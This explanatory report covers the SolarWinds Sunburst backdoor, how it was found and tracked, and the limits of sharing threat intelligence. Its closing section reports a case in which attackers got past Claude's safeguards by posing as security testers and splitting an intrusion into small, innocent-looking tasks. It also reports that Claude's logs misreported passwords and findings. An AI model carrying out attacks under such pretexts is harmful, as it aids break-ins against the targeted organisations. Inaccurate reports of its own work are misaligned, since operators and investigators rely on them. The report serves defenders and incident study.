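Programmers write software as source code, which a build system converts into the files that customers install. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, explained at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that the hackers had tampered with Orion's build rather than its source code. They tried this out in October 2019 by adding harmless code. In February 2020, according to WIRED, they used a tool that SolarWinds calls Sunspot to insert the backdoor, known as Sunburst. SolarWinds signed the finished files with its own digital certificate, as it did with every release, so customers had no reason to doubt them. Customers downloaded the tampered versions between March and June.

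According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the backdoor did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days. Mandia thought the delay was meant to stop anyone from connecting the backdoor's first network traffic with the update. The backdoor also looked for dozens of security products and either disabled them or stayed inactive. Its traffic imitated the usage reports that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds.

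Most of the 18,000 customers suffered nothing further. The US government counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the hackers had gone on to exploit. The hackers stole passwords and encryption keys from these victims, logged in as employees, and took emails and documents. Not all of these victims used Orion. Senators cited a Wall Street Journal report that the hackers had reached as many as 30 percent of victims by other means, and Mandia said the most common of these was trying passwords that had leaked from other websites.

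### Three early sightings

WIRED revealed in 2023 that the Justice Department had come across the campaign in May 2020. The other two early cases became public in December 2020. Volexity disclosed one in *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020), and Arora (2020), the chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed the other in *Palo Alto Networks Rapid Response*.

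| | Justice Department | US think tank | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Late May 2020 | July 2020 | September 2020 |
| Investigators | The department, Mandiant and Microsoft | The security company Volexity | The company's own staff |
| What they noticed | A server with a trial copy of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar system | An intruder had broken in for the third time, apparently through an Orion server | Someone tried to download Cobalt Strike, a hacking tool, to an Orion server |
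| Whom they told | SolarWinds and CISA | Not SolarWinds | SolarWinds |
| What they concluded | They never found the cause | They suspected a backdoor but found none | They thought it was an isolated incident |

Each of the three investigations had led to an Orion server, so anyone who knew of them all would have had good reason to suspect Orion itself, but SolarWinds knew of only two. The Justice Department's investigators thought that hackers had attacked the server directly, perhaps through a flaw in Orion, and SolarWinds' engineers searched their code for one but found none. If the engineers looked only at the source code, they could not have found the backdoor, because the hackers had added it during the build. The investigators and SolarWinds stopped communicating in July without having found the cause, and a month later the department bought Orion. When Palo Alto Networks contacted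 SolarWinds about its own case, that inquiry did not find the cause either.

Volexity kept its suspicion from SolarWinds because it could not explain how the breach had happened, according to a statement quoted in Vumetric's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails at US Think Tank* (2020). Someone had also restarted the affected machines several times before Volexity arrived, which erased evidence held in memory, according to a Volexity passage that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023). Volexity's caution was reasonable, but its observation might have helped SolarWinds even without an explanation, because SolarWinds had already heard about a similar one from the Justice Department.

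Volexity was also distracted because it already knew this intruder. Bloomberg's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* describes two earlier break-ins at the think tank. In the first, the hackers used several backdoors and went undetected for years. In the second, they exploited a weakness in the email server. The July attack could therefore look like another attempt by a persistent group to read a few people's emails, rather than part of a campaign against thousands of organisations.

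On 28 July, around the time Mandiant was helping the Justice Department, the tampered software infected Mandiant's own network. Mandiant, which FireEye then owned, therefore had evidence of the same attack at a client and on its own systems, but it did not discover its own breach until November. WIRED asked why the company had not mentioned the government case when announcing the campaign. A spokesperson replied only that by then it had identified other compromised customers. It is unclear whether the Justice Department's case helped FireEye find the backdoor.

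The government did not connect the cases either. The Justice Department told CISA at the time, but the National Security Agency (NSA) learned of the incident only in January 2021, on a call with staff from several agencies. An NSA spokesperson told WIRED that the agency was frustrated that it had not heard sooner.

Arora says Palo Alto Networks added indicators from the attack to its customers' security products. The indicators evidently didn't reveal the wider campaign, since the company still believed in December that the incident was isolated. The hackers used separate second-stage servers for different victims, so a server address found at one victim would probably not have appeared at another.

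The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds in October 2023 over its disclosures. According to JD Supra's *Judge dismisses most of SEC's suit against SolarWinds over cybersecurity disclosures*, the court held that the company's first notice to investors about the attack did not need to mention two customers' earlier reports of malicious activity. The SEC dropped the rest of the case on 20 November 2025 (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). Because the court's ruling concerned disclosure to investors, it did not settle whether a supplier that receives similar reports from two customers should warn the others.

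### How FireEye found the backdoor

FireEye's investigation began in November 2020, after it noticed that someone had registered an extra phone for confirming logins. It assigned almost 100 people to the investigation, most of them highly experienced. They found that hackers had been in the network for several months but had been active only occasionally, perhaps for three hours one day and a couple more a week later. The hackers had stolen, among other things, the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences.

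FireEye first tried to link the intrusion to other victims in the usual way, by asking Microsoft, US intelligence agencies and others whether they had seen the internet addresses the hackers had used. None had, and FireEye found no matching intruder in its own records, which went back 17 years.

The investigators then followed every other lead until the only one left was the earliest sign of the intrusion, which was on an Orion server. They took the software apart. The update contained 18,000 files, including 3,500 programs, and converting the programs into a readable form produced more than a million lines of low-level code. The backdoor was in one of the files. Mandia told the senators that this was the last place an investigator would look, and that getting there took thousands of hours of work. Few of the other victims could have carried out such an investigation, but once FireEye had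 identified the file, anyone with Orion could check for it in minutes.

FireEye's lawyers advised the company that it had no legal duty to disclose the breach at that point. Mandia said the company disclosed it anyway because a security company depends on trust. FireEye told its government customers before it made the breach public. The company also had a commercial interest in being the one that found the backdoor, but it took a considerable risk by admitting that hackers had stolen its tools.

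### What FireEye released and how others used it

On 13 December FireEye published an analysis of the backdoor, with file hashes, domain names and detection rules that common security products could use. It also described what the hackers did once inside. For example, they would replace a legitimate program with their own, run it and then restore the original. FireEye suggested searching logs for that sequence of changes, and for accounts that logged in from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time. It had already notified every victim it knew of.

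Volexity published its account and its own indicators the next day. It had worked out that FireEye's intruder was the group it had been fighting at the think tank. Palo Alto Networks also realised that the attack it had blocked was part of the campaign, and searched its whole network again. Once they knew that Orion had arrived with a backdoor already inside, both companies could make the connection without new evidence from their own systems.

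Most organisations could find out whether they used Orion, so the product's name was useful even to those that could not search for hashes or domains. Bloomberg contacted dozens of companies that SolarWinds had listed as customers on its website, and many, including Ericsson, Siemens and Swisscom, said they were checking whether the attack had affected them. The NSA published instructions for finding and removing the hackers, and CISA released scripts to help with the search. Microsoft used its telemetry to identify and notify about 60 customers. SolarWinds hired the security company CrowdStrike and published details of Sunspot so that other software companies could look for it in their build systems.

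### Reading victims' names in DNS records

The backdoor also revealed many of its victims to outsiders through the way it contacted the hackers. To reach a website, a computer looks up the site's internet address in the domain name system (DNS). The owner of a domain controls the server that answers lookups for names within it, so a lookup for an invented name can carry a message to the owner. Sunburst used such lookups to report to the hackers where it was installed.

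The backdoor first read the name of the organisation's internal network. It combined that name with a hardware address and an identifier stored in Windows to calculate an ID for the machine. It encoded the ID and the network name as a string of letters and digits, added the string to the front of one of four addresses ending in avsvmcloud.com, and looked up the resulting address. The hackers' server could then decode the name, letting the hackers decide whether the organisation was worth attacking.

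The reply contained an internet address that served as an instruction. Addresses in some ranges made the backdoor shut down permanently, while others made it wait or prepare for a second stage, in which it would accept the name of a new control server. Netresec's *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor* gives an example from July 2020, in which the hackers' server sent one machine instructions to wait a day, then another day, and finally, on 7 July, to stop.

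Some companies collect the domain names that computers look up and store them for years, a practice known as passive DNS. Once FireEye published the domain, researchers could search these collections for old Sunburst lookups and decode them. Truesec's *A preliminary analysis* credits RedDrip, a team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, with a decoding script. Prevasio's *Sunburst Backdoor, Part II* (2020) listed victims on 17 December, four days after FireEye's announcement, and was soon expanded with more records from the company Zetalytics.

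Netresec's *Extracting Security Products from SUNBURST DNS Beacons* includes two lookups that began with these strings:

`r1qshoj05ji05ac6eoip02jovt6i2v0c`

`olc62cocacn7u2q22v02eu`

The backdoor split long names across several lookups, so the first 16 characters of each string encode the machine's ID and the fragment's position. These characters differ between the two strings, but both sets give the ID F9A9387F7D252842, so the fragments came from the same machine. The remaining characters of the first string are `eoip02jovt6i2v0c`. Here e stands for c, o for i, i for t and p for y, which gives "city". A zero and the character after it stand for a dot. The full fragment decodes to "city.kingston." and the end of the second string, `2v02eu`, decodes to "on.ca". Together they make city.kingston.on.ca, the network of the City of Kingston in Ontario.

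A third lookup from the same machine puzzled Prevasio's analysts at first because the method that worked for the other two produced only "thx8xb", according to AlgoSec. Netresec later worked out that lookups of this kind contained the time and the security products on the machine. Kingston's Orion server was running Windows Defender in June 2020.

Security Affairs reported that the decoded lists included Cisco, Deloitte, Intel, MediaTek and Nvidia. But a name on the list showed only that a machine with the backdoor had contacted the hackers' domain, and the hackers had no further interest in most of these organisations. Some lookups contained a bit that showed whether the backdoor had entered its second stage, which happened only if the hackers had selected that victim. Netresec used this bit to identify 23 targets (*Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified*).

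Even being selected as a target did not prove that the hackers had stolen anything from an organization. Palo Alto Networks appears among the targets because of a lookup on 29 September, but the company says it blocked the attack. Network names could also be misleading. One target's network was called nsanet.local but did not belong to the NSA, and two others had names that only suggested a link to Microsoft.

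The lists were also incomplete. They omitted any organisation whose lookups nobody had stored, and any that the hackers had entered without using Orion. According to Senator Ron Wyden, the Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not have contacted the hackers from there. Cloudflare's *Trend data on the SolarWinds Orion compromise* shows that its public DNS service received a surge of requests for the hackers' domain as early as April 2020, but under its privacy policy Cloudflare could not see which users had sent them, so it could not help identify victims.

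The decoding also let researchers identify victims from FireEye's published indicators, which FireEye may not have intended. The indicators did not name victims, but some were coded lookups from organisations that the hackers had selected. Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* describes how researchers matched the IDs in these lookups with other DNS records. One ID belonged to Pima County in Arizona, and by late January 2021 the researchers had linked every ID in the set to a network name. Netresec also found lookups from selected victims that FireEye's indicators did not include. It tried to warn the targets, directly or through national incident response teams. An indicator can therefore help to find other victims and also expose the victim it came from.

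### Would the campaign have stayed hidden?

Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, asked at the hearing whether the country would still not know about the breach if FireEye had not found it and chosen to disclose it. Senator Susan Collins asked Mandia a similar question about the government. Mandia thought somebody would have uncovered the campaign eventually. He said officials had not been surprised by FireEye's findings because they had seen suspicious activity on some networks that they couldn't explain, and FireEye's discovery "connected a lot of dots for a lot of folks." When Collins asked whether any agency had acted before FireEye called, Mandia said he didn't know.

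The earlier sightings partly support Mandia's view. Investigators had come across the campaign three times in about four months, and more sightings would probably have followed. But those investigators, who included some of the most capable in the industry, had missed the backdoor. The hackers also routinely removed their backdoors once they had working passwords, so later investigators would have had less to find. The hackers had rented servers in the United States, where the law bars the NSA from monitoring networks. If FireEye had found nothing, the campaign could easily have continued for many more months, and by then many victims would have deleted the relevant logs.

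FireEye's discovery of the backdoor might have made less difference if the company had told only its customers and the government. Federal agencies could have searched their own networks, and the government might have issued a public warning. But Volexity and Palo Alto Networks connected their own evidence to the backdoor only after FireEye published. A private warning would have reached them only if somebody had included them, and nobody knew that they held relevant evidence.

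Disclosure did not reveal the whole campaign either. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that only the attacker knew everything that had happened, while companies and agencies each held part of the evidence. Warner worried that other large companies had found breaches and kept quiet. Amazon, whose data centres had hosted some of the hackers' servers, declined to testify.

### What Mandia and Smith asked of Congress

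Both men wanted a law that would require some companies to report attacks confidentially to the government. Smith thought the law should certainly cover technology companies, but probably not every small business that used their products. He was open to giving companies some protection from lawsuits in return. He also wanted the government to pass information back to the companies that investigate attacks, and to remove obstacles it had created. For example, Microsoft's federal contracts had prohibited it from telling one agency that hackers had breached another, so it had to ask each affected agency to pass on the news.

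Mandia distinguished between sharing threat intelligence and disclosing a breach. A company may have useful indicators on the first day but need three months to learn what it has lost, so if the law requires only disclosure, the indicators arrive months late. He proposed requiring "first responders", meaning anyone who investigates break-ins at other organisations, to quickly send what they found to a single agency without naming the victim. He cited as a model credit card companies' rules, which give businesses 24 hours after discovering a breach to start sharing information.

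In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (*Questions for Kevin Mandia*, 2021), Mandia explained why voluntary sharing fell short. Security companies had no general duty to share what they learned and usually needed the client's consent. The 2015 information-sharing law protected companies from some lawsuits, but only if they followed all its rules, including the removal of personal information, and some thought the risk of a mistake was too great. Companies also feared bad publicity and angry shareholders. Fewer than 300 organisations were taking part in the government's sharing program in 2018, and Mandia thought much of what it distributed was of little use. FireEye normally shared intelligence with the government through a paid subscription, so Mandia, its chief executive, was proposing to make compulsory something the company sold.

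Mandia's rule would have required Mandiant and Volexity to report what they had seen in the summer of 2020. It might not have covered Palo Alto Networks, which was investigating its own network, but Smith's reporting duty for technology companies probably would have. A single agency could then have known about all three Orion servers by the end of September. That might still not have been enough, because CISA already knew about the Justice Department's server and had not found the backdoor. Software that compared only internet addresses would probably have found no match among the reports, so an analyst would have had to notice that all three mentioned Orion.

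## 2020–2026: Attackers who use separate servers for each victim

Microsoft's analysts later found that the SolarWinds hackers had prepared separate malware and a separate control server for nearly every machine they took over. This explained why nobody FireEye asked had seen its intruder's internet addresses before.

Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) describes how the hackers used the Orion backdoor to install Cobalt Strike on selected machines. No two copies that Microsoft examined used the same domain. File names, folders, timestamps, the form of the web requests and even the passwords on compressed archives also varied, including between machines on one network. Microsoft called this an "incredible effort" that other attackers don't normally make. It concluded that the hackers wanted to stop a victim that found one infected machine from finding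 the rest, and to prevent "effective sharing of threat intel between victims."

The hackers also hid the link between Cobalt Strike and the backdoor. The backdoor changed a Windows setting so that Cobalt Strike would start the next time Windows ran a certain routine program, and a script then erased the change. An investigator who found Cobalt Strike would see nothing to suggest that Orion had started it. This may be one reason investigators could find an intruder on an Orion server without finding the backdoor.

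But the hackers could not make everything unique to each victim. All 18,000 customers had received the same backdoor, which began by contacting the same domain. Once that domain was public, Microsoft searched its telemetry for machines that had made encrypted connections to other, innocent-looking domains soon after contacting it. It found a handful of cases from May and June 2020 and used them to work out how the second stage began.

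The hackers also repeated some habits. Many function names in their malware began with "Tk", and they installed it between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC. Microsoft suggested searching for the "Tk" names, but these imitate Tk, a legitimate toolkit for building windows and buttons, so the search would also find harmless programs.

Other spies, including BRICKSTORM's operators, have taken similar care.

### Relay networks

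An intruder who wants a new address for each victim no longer has to set up every server. In May 2024 Mandiant described operational relay box (ORB) networks, which Chinese espionage groups use to disguise where their traffic comes from. According to Dark Reading's *Chinese 'ORB' Networks Conceal APTs, Render Static IoCs Irrelevant*, these networks consist of rented servers plus hijacked routers and smart devices, and their operators provide them as a service. The intruder's traffic reaches the victim through the network, so the victim's logs record only the last machine in the chain, which may be a home router.

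Mandiant found that an address may remain part of such a network for as little as 31 days, Computer Weekly reported. Chinese contractors that run the networks seem to compete on how much of their equipment they can replace each month. Several groups may use one network at the same time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Rely on Covert Proxy Networks to Evade Detection* describes one such shared network, SPACEHOP, which relays traffic through machines in the United States, Europe and the Middle East. MITRE ATT&CK's *FLORAHOX Activity* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes another, which also sends traffic through the anonymity service Tor. Investigators saw the FLORAHOX network in use from January 2019 to May 2024.

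Mandiant called the effect on defenders "IOC extinction" (IOC stands for "indicator of compromise"). The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) used the same phrase when it published a joint advisory with Britain's NCSC and other agencies in April 2026. The agencies warned that groups linked to China had moved from servers they obtained individually to large networks of hacked routers, and that indicators now disappear as quickly as defenders discover them.

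The phrase somewhat exaggerates the problem for searches of old logs, which still contain the addresses of abandoned routers. But if company A reports a router's address, company B needs to know exactly when the router was part of the network, because one of B's own employees might have logged in through it from home. The intruder may also have reached B through a different router, in which case the address A reported doesn't help.

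When attacker groups share a network, a match might lead B to a different intruder from the one that broke into A. B would still benefit from the discovery, but its investigators might waste time looking for the malware that A had found, and A would learn nothing about its own breach from B's findings.

### How often two observers record the same indicator

Several research teams have measured the overlap between indicator feeds, which are regularly updated lists that companies and volunteers sell or give away. They did not compare victims' logs, so their results are only indirect evidence of how often indicators from one victim would appear in another's logs.

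*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) came closest to the question by comparing what two leading security companies knew about the same intruders. High-end threat-intelligence subscriptions cost about $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and their licences forbid customers to share the data with researchers. One team member therefore interned at an organisation that subscribed to both companies' services, and shared only overall results with the rest of the team.

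Both companies tracked 22 of the same groups between 2013 and 2018. On average, only 2.8 percent of the internet addresses, 4.0 percent of the domains and 2.5 percent of the file hashes that they attributed to a group appeared in both companies' data. The highest overlap for any group was 21 percent, for internet addresses. In a separate check of 44 indicators that both companies listed in late 2018, one company typically published an indicator more than a month after the other. By then, an address in a relay network might already be out of use.

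Intruders who use separate servers for each victim would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. Each company may have seen only a small part of each group's activity. The two companies also used different names for the groups, so a mistake in matching the names would make the overlap look smaller. Bouwman and colleagues inferred that the companies were either not searching their own telemetry for each other's indicators or finding little when they did.

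The chance of connecting two victims can be high even when few of their indicators overlap. If each victim has 50 indicators and only one appears on both lists, the overlap is about 1 percent, but a search for all 50 would still find the connection. The connection depends on whether the intruder reused anything at all, which an average across thousands of indicators can't show for a particular pair of victims.

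The overlap is also small for attacks that are much less selective. For *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 of file hashes between December 2017 and July 2018, and grouped the addresses by the kind of activity reported. Among addresses that had scanned the internet for vulnerable machines, 73 percent appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88 percent for password guessing and more than 97 percent for each of the other four categories, including malware servers and spam. The pattern was much the same in data from 2016.

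To see how much the feeds were missing, Li and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. A machine that contacts many of them in quick succession is probably scanning the internet. In three months the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and the nine scanning feeds together contained only 1.7 percent of them. The telescope also recorded 85 percent of the addresses in those feeds, so one observer with a very wide view could see most of what the smaller ones had noticed separately. This worked because scanners contact almost everyone, whereas a spy who breaks into a few chosen companies has no reason to contact unused addresses.

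*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined 10.4 million entries that ten public sources published between 2014 and 2023. Only 4.1 percent duplicated an entry from another source. The sources shared malicious web addresses quickly, with 72 percent appearing no later than the day someone first submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files and links with dozens of security products. They were much slower with files. Only two sources listed an early sample of WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, and they did so 96 and 109 days after it reached VirusTotal. A company that kept its logs for 90 days would have deleted its earliest evidence by then.

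### A community that anyone could join

More people may need to share threat information. In March 2020 a security specialist at Sophos founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, in which volunteers and companies pooled evidence of attacks that exploited the pandemic. Anyone could join, and the resulting list of malicious domains was free for anyone to use. More than 4,000 people and organisations signed up within three months.

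Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition to study it (*Helping hands*, 2022). They found that only 47 of the 738 users accepted into its group for submitting indicators had submitted any, and that ten of those 47 supplied 90 percent of the total. Most of the published list came from security companies.

Only 5.14 percent of user-submitted domains reached the list. The coalition checked each one with VirusTotal, published it automatically if at least ten security products flagged it as malicious, and dropped it if fewer than four did. Volunteers were supposed to review the rest by hand, but there were probably too few to keep up. These thresholds kept most mistakes off the list but favoured domains that many companies already knew about. A control server set up by an intruder for a single victim would almost certainly fail such a test.

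The coalition was more useful when it kept to its original subject, COVID-19. Others had already acted against 58.4 percent of all the domains on its list, for example by blocking them, before the coalition published them. For domains related to COVID-19, the figure was only 25.1 percent. This is encouraging for a small community that concentrates on a threat others are not watching closely, although the coalition was trying to block criminals' websites rather than find spies who had already broken in.

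### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has run its own exchange since 2016. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), now operated by CISA, lets companies, federal agencies and foreign partners send and receive indicators in a form their security software can read. Participation is free and voluntary. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG) has repeatedly examined the system. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made only limited progress in improving the quality of the information. The office's later figures show that the system depended on a few participants.

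| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general's 2024 report highlighted the 93 percent fall in shared indicators between 2020 and 2022. According to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, CISA attributed part of the fall to a federal partner that had supplied about nine million indicators and then stopped sharing. The Record reported that CISA put its spending on information sharing at $31 million in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 but could not provide a more detailed breakdown, so the inspector general could not judge whether the system was worth its cost.

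The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) traces most of it to a single cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the one for federal agencies. CISA had also done too little to recruit new members.

These totals don't measure how many breaches anyone discovered with the system's help. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten, all private organisations, replied. Those it interviewed found AIS useful, but organisations that valued it were probably more likely to answer. One address from another company that the same spies had attacked could help a victim more than ten million indicators, but that company would have to choose to share it.

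### Sharing tradecraft instead

Defenders often respond to these problems by proposing to share information about intruders' tradecraft, which is at the top of Bianco's pyramid of pain because it is the hardest thing for intruders to change. A group that uses a new server for each victim may still work in much the same way every time.

The SolarWinds hackers used separate servers for each victim, but Microsoft published some of their habits so that others could look for the same behaviour. Before a long session on a victim's network, the hackers switched off the recording of certain Windows events, and they switched it back on afterwards. Before exploring a network, they added firewall rules that reduced the traffic their searches would produce, and they later removed the rules.

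But searching for behaviour requires more detailed records than searching for an address. In the example at the start, company B needed only its firewall logs. B would need a history of each computer's settings to find a brief change in what Windows records. It would need a record of which programs had run, and what had launched each one, to find a program that started in an unusual way. Such records take up far more space than a list of connections, so they are more expensive to keep for a year. The hackers could also switch off some of the recording, although doing so might itself leave a trace.

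False alarms are a greater problem when searching for tradecraft, because it can look like normal work. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers that each start 1,000 programs a day, and a search wrongly flags one start in every 100,000. That produces 100 false alarms a day, or about 18,000 in a search of the past six months. At ten minutes each, they would take an analyst 3,000 hours to check. The company could remove most of the false alarms by searching for two suspicious actions on one machine within an hour, but it would then miss an intruder who had changed either action.

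In 14 interviews for their 2020 comparison, Bouwman and colleagues found that users of paid services worried less about missing threats than about wasting analysts' time on false alarms. A manager at a company that monitors other firms' networks described phoning a customer at two in the morning about an alert that turned out to be false, and said this happened very often. Such users will prefer a short list of reliable addresses to a description of behaviour that they must adapt to their own network.

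This may partly explain why organisations share so little tradecraft in a usable form. More than 90 percent of the entries that Jin and colleagues collected were indicators, mostly simple ones such as file hashes and web addresses. In the older of the two data formats they studied, only 3,482 of 3.8 million indicator entries, or 0.09 percent, came with a rule that security software could use to detect an attack. About 19 percent of the entries meant to name an attacker instead named a piece of malware or a method.

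Sharing tradecraft is therefore most useful to organisations that have detailed records and analysts who can interpret them. Microsoft had both and could start from the backdoor's domain, but it still spent what it called "countless hours" analysing telemetry from machines with the Orion backdoor.

Intruders could use AI to write different malware for each machine, without the unusual effort this took the SolarWinds hackers. Defenders could use it to check thousands of alarms that their analysts have no time to read. Hashes would then become even less useful for connecting victims, but searching for tradecraft would become practical for more companies, if they had kept the necessary records.

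## 2020–2026: Warnings from companies that see many customers' systems

Companies that collect telemetry from many customers can find victims that have not noticed an intruder, or have noticed one and told nobody. Once analysts learn how an intruder behaved at one customer, they search their central records for the same behaviour at others, check the matches and warn those affected.

Some attacks form a visible pattern only when many companies' records are combined. In a password spray, an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. This causes only one or two failed logins per account, which is too few to lock it, and any single company could attribute them to staff forgetting their passwords. Smith (2021), in *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity*, explains that Microsoft hashes the passwords from failed logins and compares the hashes across millions of organisations that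 use its cloud services. If the same wrong password turns up at thousands of unrelated organisations within hours, an attacker is probably trying it. Smith attributes more than a third of account compromises to password sprays.

Microsoft was receiving 8 trillion signals a day from its products when Smith wrote that testimony. By October 2023 the figure was 65 trillion, according to Microsoft's podcast *Public Sector Future* (2023). A signal may be just a routine login, so these totals show how much data Microsoft has to search rather than how many intrusions it can find.

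Google began warning users about suspected state-backed attacks on their accounts in 2012. Microsoft adopted a similar policy in 2015, and in 2021 Apple began warning iPhone owners about the kind of spyware that governments buy. Victims of such spyware may see no sign of it. Microsoft's *A moment of reckoning* (2020) describes Pegasus, a program that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to governments and that could infect a phone through a WhatsApp call, even if the owner didn't answer. WhatsApp found that NSO had used Pegasus to access more than 1,400 devices.

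A warning may mean that hackers got into an organisation's systems or only that they tried. Microsoft sent more than 13,000 warnings about state-backed hackers in the two years to September 2020, but Smith describes the recipients as customers that hackers had "threatened or compromised", so the total doesn't show how many breaches Microsoft found. Breached customers need to find out what the hackers took and whether they still have access. Customers warned of an attempted attack would be wise to check too, because the sender may have seen one attempt fail and missed another that succeeded.

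### Microsoft's notices in December 2020

According to Smith, Microsoft learned of the SolarWinds campaign only when FireEye contacted it in late November 2020. Until then, Microsoft had some of the evidence but did not know what to look for.

Once Microsoft had details of the backdoor, it could use records from Defender, its antivirus software, to see which customers had installed the tampered Orion update. The hackers could have attacked any of these customers. To find the organisations they had attacked, Microsoft searched for traces of the hackers in Office 365, its online email and document service. In about 15 percent of the cases it identified, the hackers had forged the digital tokens that Office 365 accepts as proof of identity, and in the rest they had obtained working credentials in other ways.

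Microsoft said that by 17 December it was notifying more than 40 customers whom the hackers had breached. About 80 percent were in the United States and the rest were in seven other countries, including Belgium, Israel and Mexico. By February the total was 60, half of them technology and communications companies. Microsoft could see the hackers arrive in Office 365 but not how they had first entered a customer's network, so it gave all of the customers indicators to search for in their own logs. Dozens of the 60 asked for more help.

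Smith wrote that Microsoft was the first to recognise the breach at every victim it notified. That overstates Microsoft's role if the Justice Department was among them, since the department's investigators had found a suspicious Orion server in May. But most of the 60 victims had probably noticed nothing before Microsoft told them.

Microsoft could not see intruders who stayed on a victim's own servers or used another company's cloud, though its investigators had come across some victims of this kind while helping customers. The US government counted about 109 American victims, so even if all 60 of Microsoft's notices had gone to American organisations, about 49 victims would have been missing from Microsoft's list. Smith warned that studying only the victims Microsoft had found would distort any analysis of the attack. He also thought undiscovered victims were especially likely in countries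 where fewer organisations had moved to the cloud.

### The warning to CrowdStrike

On 15 December, Microsoft's threat intelligence team contacted CrowdStrike, which had its own telemetry from thousands of customers and was about to help SolarWinds investigate. According to CrowdStrike (2020), Microsoft had found abnormal requests to its cloud services from a Microsoft cloud account that a reseller of Microsoft's products used to manage CrowdStrike's Office licences. The account had sent the requests over a 17-hour period several months earlier, and somebody had tried to use it to read CrowdStrike's email. The attempt failed because CrowdStrike did not use Office 365 for email.

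The activity took place in Microsoft's cloud and came from another company's account, so CrowdStrike's own sensors were of little use and only Microsoft could easily have noticed it. CrowdStrike then searched all its systems for the indicators Microsoft supplied and found no sign of a breach.

CrowdStrike's staff struggled to find out which resellers had access to the company's account and what they were allowed to do. Microsoft had not documented many of the necessary steps, and some of the information was visible only to an administrator with full control of the account. CrowdStrike released a free tool to help other customers check their settings, but it could not retrieve the resellers' permissions, so customers had to look those up by hand. Other customers might therefore have had trouble acting on a similar warning.

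Two days after the warning, Smith told The Washington Post that Microsoft knew of no customers that "this hacker" had attacked through its cloud services. *Russian hackers compromised Microsoft cloud customers through third party* contrasts that statement with the notice to CrowdStrike. The two could be consistent, since Microsoft may not yet have linked the reseller's account to the SolarWinds hackers. CrowdStrike said on 23 December it knew of no such link.

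### AI developers as a new kind of observer

AI developers can discover intrusions by seeing how attackers use their models. Hackers may give a model the names of their targets, run commands through it and have it sort the data they steal. The developer's records can therefore identify victims that have never been its customers, much as the logs on the Shady RAT server did for McAfee. The developer may also see the evidence during the attack.

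In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an extortion scheme against at least 17 organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a later campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and they divided the attacks into small tasks that looked legitimate in isolation.

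The group's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations "as appropriate." It did not publish the number of notices.

Claude had kept notes for the operators on the systems it found, the passwords it collected and the data it extracted. Few victims would have logs this detailed of an intrusion, but the notes could be wrong, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. An investigator would still need to confirm any break-in that the notes recorded as successful. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among the about 30 targets.

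Banning the accounts stopped the hackers from using Claude but did not remove them from victims' networks. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its network access on to other teams, so victims needed a warning to get the intruders out. The public report could not serve as that warning because it named no victims and contained no indicators that other organisations could search for.

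Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes indicators, such as internet addresses and domains, for several groups. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table adds the 2025 campaign for comparison.

| Attackers | Organisations targeted | Organisations breached |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | A handful |
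| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 | At least 8 |
| Chinese-speaking group based in Hunan | About 50 | At least 3 |
| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 | At least 14 |
| Russian-speaking criminal attacking AI companies | About 30 | Not given |

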